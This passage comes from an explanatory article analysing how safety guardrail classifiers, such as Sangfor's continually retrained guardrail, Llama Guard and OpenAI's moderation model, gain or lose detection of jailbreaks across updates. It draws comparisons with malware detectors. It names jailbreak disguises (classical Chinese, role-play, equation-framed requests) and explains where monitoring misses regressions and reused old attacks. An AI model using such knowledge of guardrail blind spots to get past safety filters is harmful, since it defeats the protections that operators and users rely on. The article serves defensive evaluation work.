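| 3. Dangerous safety advice | 128 / 56 | 61.0 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| 4. Help with gambling | 357 / 399 | 52.4 | 98.6 | 98.2 |
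| 5. Role-play | 1,260 / 643 | 84.1 | 98.4 | 97.9 |
| 6. Requests disguised as equations | 413 / 497 | 58.0 | 97.0 | 97.0 |

Once the guardrail had learned a threat, its F1 on that threat never fell by more than 0.9 points between consecutive versions. This is good evidence of "no regression" when regression is measured separately on each test set.

The evidence is much weaker for dangerous safety advice, which was rare in live traffic. An F1 of 99.2 on that set corresponds to about two errors. Even if there were no false positives on its 56 harmless cases, the true false positive rate could still be as high as about 5%.

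A round starts when Sangfor's security team confirms a threat and collects at least 30 examples. Language models then write about 4,000 new examples, half of them harmless. For a jailbreak, they apply the same disguise to harmful and harmless requests, so that the guardrail doesn't learn to block the disguise. For a new kind of harm, every harmless example covers the same subject as the harmful ones. A question about how banks can detect illegal transfers might be paired with one about betting systems.

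Next, the deployed guardrail classifies each example eight times to show which ones are hard for it. The system keeps all the hard examples and some of the easy ones. When the researchers left the easy ones out of the gambling update, the new version flagged 8.8% of the harmless test cases instead of 1.5%.

(They report a loss of 9 F1 points from the same change in the role-play update, but that figure seems to be a copying error. It is identical to the true positive rate, and the other published numbers give a loss of about 5 points.)

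The paper is inconsistent about where training starts. One equation starts from the deployed version, but the descriptions of the method, the training settings and the results all fit cumulative retraining from the base model, which is almost certainly what Sangfor did.

The retained data probably include the original 200,000 records. If so, the 2,000 to 2,800 examples kept for a new threat make up only about 1% of the training set, whereas incremental fine-tuning would train mostly or entirely on new examples.

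### The release rule and the corrective stage

After supervised training, the system chooses between three actions:

- If F1 on the new threat is below 90, it generates new data and repeats the round.
- If the new version passes Sangfor's release rule (at least 95 on the new threat, and no more than 5 points lost on any earlier one), it releases that version.
- Otherwise, it runs a corrective stage of reinforcement learning and applies the same thresholds again.

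After two failures, the security team takes over.

The corrective stage uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The guardrail answers each prompt eight times, and each answer gets a reward, r. In the standard form of the method, training makes an answer more or less likely according to how its reward compares with the others:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}$$

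If all eight answers get the same reward, the prompt has no effect on training. GRPO is therefore weak on attacks that the guardrail confidently misses, as on-policy training usually is. If the correct verdict has a probability of 2%, all eight answers will be wrong 0.98⁸ ≈ 85% of the time. Running supervised training first largely avoids this problem.

Sangfor's reward penalises missed harm more than false alarms, and it gives the most weight to prompts that the guardrail still often gets wrong. The stage uses all the accumulated data, old and new.

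Two of the six rounds needed a corrective stage. For version 5, Ming and colleagues report F1 before and after that stage, which shows how much supervised retraining alone had lowered the score.

| Threat | Version 4 | Version 5, supervised only | Version 5, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese | 95.2 | 93.8 | 96.4 |
| False territorial claims | 99.4 | 97.6 | 99.0 |
| Dangerous safety advice | 99.6 | 97.6 | 99.2 |
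| Gambling | 98.6 | 97.0 | 99.0 |
| Role-play (new in this round) | 87.3 | 93.5 | 98.4 |
| Equations (not yet learned) | 66.6 | 73.2 | 68.7 |

Supervised retraining lowered F1 on all four old threats by 1.5 to 2 points, even though their examples were still in the training data. On false territorial claims, the drop from 99.4 to 97.6 nearly quadrupled the number of wrong verdicts, from about 26 to about 97 out of 3,829. The release rule allows a drop of up to 5 points, which would have meant eight or nine times as many errors as before retraining.

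The corrective stage repaired most of this damage, but the system ran it only because the role-play score was 93.5, below the required 95. If supervised training had raised that score to 95, the system would have released the new version with losses on all four old threats.

It is also unclear how much of the repair came from reinforcement learning. The corrective stage trained for another three passes over the accumulated data, and the researchers didn't compare it with the same amount of extra supervised training.

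The bottom row of the table shows that supervised training on role-play raised F1 on requests disguised as equations, a threat the guardrail hadn't yet been trained on, but the corrective stage then removed most of that gain. This isn't a regression from version 4, which scored even lower. But further training on known threats may make a guardrail worse at handling unfamiliar ones. The evidence is mixed, because the corrective stage for version 1 raised F1 from 69.4 to 71.3 on dangerous safety advice, which was also unfamiliar at that point.

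### Losses that the main test sets miss

Sangfor's six test sets come from its own traffic. According to the paper's appendix, they consist of harmful cases that the guardrail missed and harmless ones that it wrongly flagged, with some harmless cases written by the security team. They can't consist only of errors, because version 4 scored 87.3 on the role-play set before it was trained on that threat. But if past failures are overrepresented, the test sets will exaggerate how much each update improved the guardrail on its new threat.

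As a check, the researchers also reproduced three published jailbreaks, one for each disguise. These sets contain only harmful prompts, so false positives are impossible and F1 depends only on the true positive rate, R:

$$F_1 = \frac{2R}{1+R} \quad\Rightarrow\quad R = \frac{F_1}{2-F_1}$$

This makes it possible to work out how many of the 500 published classical Chinese attacks each version caught.

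| Version | F1 on Sangfor's classical Chinese traffic | F1 on published attacks | Published attacks caught, of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.7 | 94.0 | 443 |
| 2 | 96.1 | 91.7 | 423 |
| 3 | 95.6 | 97.3 | 474 |
| 4 | 95.2 | 94.6 | 449 |
| 5 | 96.4 | 93.1 | 435 |
| 6 | 96.2 | 94.0 | About 444 |

Between versions 3 and 5, the true positive rate on these attacks fell from 94.8% to 87.0%. Version 5 missed at least 39 attacks that version 3 had caught, which is too many to be sampling noise if the attacks are reasonably independent. Meanwhile, F1 on Sangfor's own classical Chinese traffic rose slightly. Both updates would have passed the release rule even if it had included the published attacks, because F1 fell by only 2.7 and 1.6 points.

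The new threats in these rounds, gambling and role-play, have no obvious connection to classical Chinese. Version 3 of the guardrail added dangerous safety advice, which also has no obvious connection, and caught 51 more of the same attacks than version 2. Retraining from the base model probably shifts this score by several points each time, whatever the new data are. That fits the experiments on text classifiers, where restarting from the base model caused more negative flips than continuing from the old model.

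The researchers also tested every version on six public safety benchmarks. The largest drop was on OpenAI's moderation set, where F1 fell from 77.8 to 73.8 in version 4, which added gambling, and recovered to 77.0 in the next version. The stated release rule covers only earlier threat scenarios, so these benchmarks don't seem to have been part of the decision. Even if they had been, the rule would have allowed a 4-point drop. The paper doesn't give the true and false positive rates for this drop, so version 4 may have missed more harm, blocked more harmless prompts, or both.

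From version 0 to version 6, F1 rose on five of the six benchmarks and fell by 0.2 points on OpenAI's. Ming and colleagues then repeated all six updates with three other base models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, which is the closest the paper comes to repeat runs. Across the four models and six benchmarks, F1 rose in 17 cases and fell in 7, with an average gain of 0.7 points and a largest loss of 1.7. This is fairly strong evidence that this kind of retraining doesn't steadily erode general performance. However, the paper reports results for only the first and last versions of the other three models, so we can't tell whether they had a temporary drop like the one in version 4.

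### A cheaper update that forgot little

In one comparison with a different way of updating, the researchers used the *AdaptiveGuard* method to fine-tune "the deployed guardrail" with a LoRA adapter, giving it the same 4,000 new examples for each threat. They don't specify which version they started from. If it was version 0, the adapter reduced general performance very little, with F1 falling by at most 0.9 points on any of the six public benchmarks and rising by 1.4 and 3.9 points on two of them.

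This result is better than the *AdaptiveGuard* experiments would suggest. The updates in those experiments used only harmful prompts, while about half of the examples here were harmless, which may explain the difference.

The adapter learned the new threats less well than full retraining did. Its F1 was lower than version 6's by 2.7 points on classical Chinese, 3.4 on role-play, 4.5 on equations and 11.9 on gambling. However, it caught 517 of 529 published role-play attacks, while version 6 caught 499. The paper doesn't make clear whether a single adapter learned the threats one after another, so the result may not show how well the method preserves protection over a series of updates.

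The adapter never learned the other two threats, false territorial claims and dangerous safety advice, because *AdaptiveGuard* trains only when it detects unusual inputs and these look like ordinary text.

Existing open guardrails did much worse than Sangfor's on most of the new threats, but some of that gap is a difference in policy. Llama Guard 3 had an F1 of 0.9 out of 100 on false territorial claims, probably because most guardrails don't treat a claim that Chongqing belongs to South Korea as harmful. Chinese content rules make detecting such claims a priority for Sangfor's customers.

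### What live monitoring can find

Besides reports from customers and its own testers, Sangfor has an automatic way to find new kinds of harm. It converts each conversation into a vector and measures how far it is from the 10 most similar training examples:

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{x' \in \text{nearest } 10}\big(1 - \cos(\phi(x), \phi(x'))\big)$$

Here φ(x) is the vector for conversation x. The system keeps conversations that score higher than 99% of the training examples, measured the same way. It groups similar ones, and the security team reviews any group of at least 30.

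This method can find a threat nobody has named, but it is poorly suited to finding regressions. An attack the guardrail has stopped catching still closely resembles examples in the training data, so it gets a low score and the system ignores it. The threshold changes after each update so that a threat the guardrail has learned no longer counts as new. If a later version stops catching that threat, Sangfor has to find out from its test sets, its own testers or a customer.

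### Cost, and what one company's record can show

A round takes about 16 hours. The security team spends 2 hours confirming the threat, then generating the data takes 5 hours, checking it takes 3, and training on eight H100 GPUs takes 6. The corrective stage adds about 8 hours. Sangfor's manual process used to take 40 to 90 hours.

During the period the paper covers, 15 threats required an update, and the system handled 14 of them without the security team having to take over. The exception was an attack in a language with little training data. The language models that generate the examples were weak in that language, and the round failed twice.

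The paper gives results for only six of the 15 threats and describes those six as representative. It doesn't explain how the other eight successful updates fit into the sequence from version 0 to version 6. If Sangfor deployed them between those versions, the published series leaves out more than half of the changes that could have caused a regression.

The researchers, several of whom work for Sangfor, chose the threats, built the test sets and set the release rule. Nobody outside the company has confirmed the results, though they may still be right, and the published tables include some unflattering ones. The results show that a single model can be trained on at least six new threats with small average losses, but not whether another design would have lost less, because the researchers didn't compare their guardrail with specialist models behind a router.

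The researchers have released all nine test sets, but to run that comparison, others would also need training data for the same threats, which the release doesn't include.

### Two guardrails merged into one

Developers of open guardrails publish a model card with each version, describing how they trained and tested it. Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B* card describes how Meta replaced two specialised models, an 8-billion-parameter model for text and an 11-billion-parameter model for images, with a single 12-billion-parameter model. Meta trained the new model on a blend of the data from both, together with new multilingual and multi-image data. The table gives its results on Meta's internal tests, with the change from the older model in brackets.

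| Test | True positive rate | False positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English text | 69% (+4) | 11% (−3) | 61 (+8) |
| Text in seven other languages | 43% (−2) | 3% (−1) | 51 (0) |
| One image | 41% (+10) | 9% (0) | 38 (+8) |
| Several images | 61% (+20) | 9% (−1) | 52 (+17) |

The merged model did better than the old version on English text and on images. In the other languages, it caught 2 percentage points less of the harmful content. F1 doesn't show this loss because the merged model also flagged fewer harmless responses. For the same reason, a lower threshold might restore the old true positive rate. The 2-point loss is an average over seven languages, so gains in some could hide a large drop in another.

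The comparison doesn't show whether one guardrail is better than two, because Meta also changed the base model and added training data, which could account for all of the gains. The older image model couldn't take several images at once, so it received only the last one, which explains at least part of the 20-point gain. Still, merging two specialised models didn't cause a large average loss in this case.

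The previous card, Meta's *Llama Guard 3 8B*, contains a small regression that is easy to overlook. On XSTest, a public test designed to reveal over-blocking, Llama Guard 3 had the same F1 as Llama Guard 2 and a lower false positive rate. The card presents this as an improvement. But with P harmful prompts in the test, of which the guardrail catches TP, and FP false positives, F1 is

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{TP + FP + P}$$

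If false positives fall and F1 stays the same, true positives must fall too. Unless rounding hid a change in F1, Llama Guard 3 therefore caught fewer of the harmful prompts than Llama Guard 2. That may have been a good trade on a test of over-blocking, but an owner who replaced version 2 with version 3 would need to know about it.

Neither card includes data on negative flips, but an owner can download both versions of an open guardrail, run them on their own prompts, and count the flips before switching.

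### Guardrails that change without the customer

Customers of a hosted guardrail have less control. OpenAI's *Moderation* guide directs developers to a model name that ends in "latest", so customers can receive OpenAI's planned upgrades without doing anything. OpenAI's *omni moderation information for developers* reports tests from the September 26, 2024 release and states that they don't cover more recent models.

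An upgrade could change what a customer's website shows. In the guide's example, a frame from a war film scores 0.38 for graphic violence, so a website that hides images scoring above 0.35 would hide it. If an upgraded model scored the same frame 0.33, the website would start showing it, even though nobody there had changed anything.

A customer can guard against this by keeping an archive of labelled content with its old scores and regularly running it through the service. OpenAI doesn't charge for moderation requests, so the main cost is labelling the archive. If a new threshold doesn't restore the old verdicts, the customer may have to find another way to catch what the service now misses, because they can't retrain the model.

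OpenAI also advises developers to use the scores as inputs to their own policies rather than to block content automatically. A regression would then have less effect, because a person or a second system could still catch a wrong score.

### Malware detectors updated month by month

The same problem has a much longer history in malware detection. Antivirus companies receive hundreds of thousands of new files a day, and attackers keep changing their software to avoid detection. Researchers also have large collections of dated files, so they can replay years of real changes in the order they happened.

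*On the Limitations of Continual Learning for Malware Classification* (Rahman, Wright and Coull, 2022) tested 11 continual-learning methods on malware. None worked well for separating malicious files from harmless ones as both changed over time. Simply replaying 20% to 50% of the old data did significantly better than all 11 and required 35% to 50% less training than retraining on everything.

Rahman, Coull and colleagues (2025), in *MADAR*, measured how much old data a detector needs. They trained small neural networks on Windows files from 2018, adding one month at a time, and on Android apps from 2008 to 2016, adding one year at a time. After each update, they tested the detector on every period so far. The table gives the average accuracy across these tests, with old files chosen at random.

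| Old files replayed in each update | Windows | Android |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.1% | 94.4% |
| 1,000 | 93.6% | 95.3% |
| 10,000 | 94.1% | 96.4% |
| 50,000 | 95.3% | 96.9% |
| 200,000 | 95.9% | 97.1% |
| 400,000 | 96.0% | 97.2% |
| All (up to about 680,000) | 96.4% | 97.3% |

Every increase in replay brought the detectors closer to full retraining, but no random sample quite matched it. On Windows files, replaying 1,000 old examples recovered only about 15% of the accuracy lost without replay, whereas 50 stored prompts prevented most of the damage in the chat-model experiments. This is probably because the Windows data are more varied. They contain about 2,900 named malware families (groups of programs with similar code), and these change quickly. Of the 913 families present in January, only 551 appeared in February, along with 425 new ones. A guardrail that covers many kinds of attack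 probably needs more old data than a chatbot that only has to keep refusing.

The averages understate forgetting because they include the newest period, which the detector has just learned. If the whole gap between no replay and full retraining on Windows comes from older months, the average loss on those months is about 4.5 points instead of 3.3.

Accuracy is also a poor measure for the Android data because about 89% of the apps are harmless, so a detector that called every app harmless would score about 89%. A detector that scored 94.4% could still miss about half of the malware if all its errors were missed malware. Rahman and colleagues report that their conclusions didn't change when they also calculated precision, recall and F1 for some of the experiments, but they don't publish those figures.

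Rahman and colleagues selected a mix of typical and unusual old files from each family. This helped when there was little room for old data. With 1,000 Android apps, accuracy rose from 95.3% to 95.8%. With 50,000 or more, a random sample was just as good. For a guardrail owner, keeping more old data is probably more useful than selecting it cleverly.

Two standard methods did worse than no protection. Experience replay and A-GEM both scored about 80% on Windows with 1,000 stored files and 70% with 400,000. On Android they scored between 40% and 57%, far below a detector that labels everything harmless. A-GEM had worked well on chat models fine-tuned with harmless data. The low scores, and the drop on Windows with more memory, suggest that the methods were badly tuned for this data, so the results are weak evidence of what replay can achieve. But they show that an owner shouldn't assume a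 method will transfer from one kind of classifier to another.

### Naming the threat is harder than detecting it

Forgetting was far worse when the classifier had to name the malware family. In one test on Windows malware, the researchers started with 50 families and added five at a time. The classifier's average accuracy was 26.5% when trained without old data, compared with 86.5% for full retraining. Guardrails that report a category of harm as well as a verdict may have the same problem. An owner who tests only the verdict could miss it, and a self-harm case could then go to the fraud team.

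Another test shows that perfect routing isn't enough if the specialists share weights that continue to change. The researchers divided 100 families into 20 groups of five and told the classifier which group each file belonged to, as a router that never makes a mistake would. Trained without old data, the classifier was still only 74.6% accurate on Windows malware, compared with 97.0% for full retraining. Each group had its own outputs, but all the groups shared the rest of the network, so later training could still damage what the earlier outputs depended on.

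### How far the comparison with malware goes

The malware detectors were small networks trained from scratch on about 2,000 measurements per file. A guardrail usually starts from a language model that has already learned a great deal about text, so it may forget less. The labels also differ, because a company's policy determines whether a prompt about gambling is acceptable but not whether a program steals passwords.

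Rahman and colleagues describe a "retrograde malware attack", in which someone reuses old malware after a detector has been updated only on new files. They don't report a real case, but the attack would take little skill, because the malware already exists. Old jailbreaks are just as easy to reuse against guardrails, and many are public.

The amount of training data also differs. An antivirus company can accumulate more than a billion files over a detector's lifetime, so it has a strong reason to avoid retraining on all of them. Sangfor's guardrail started with about 200,000 records, and each round of supervised training takes 48 GPU-hours, so saving computation is a weak reason to leave out old data.
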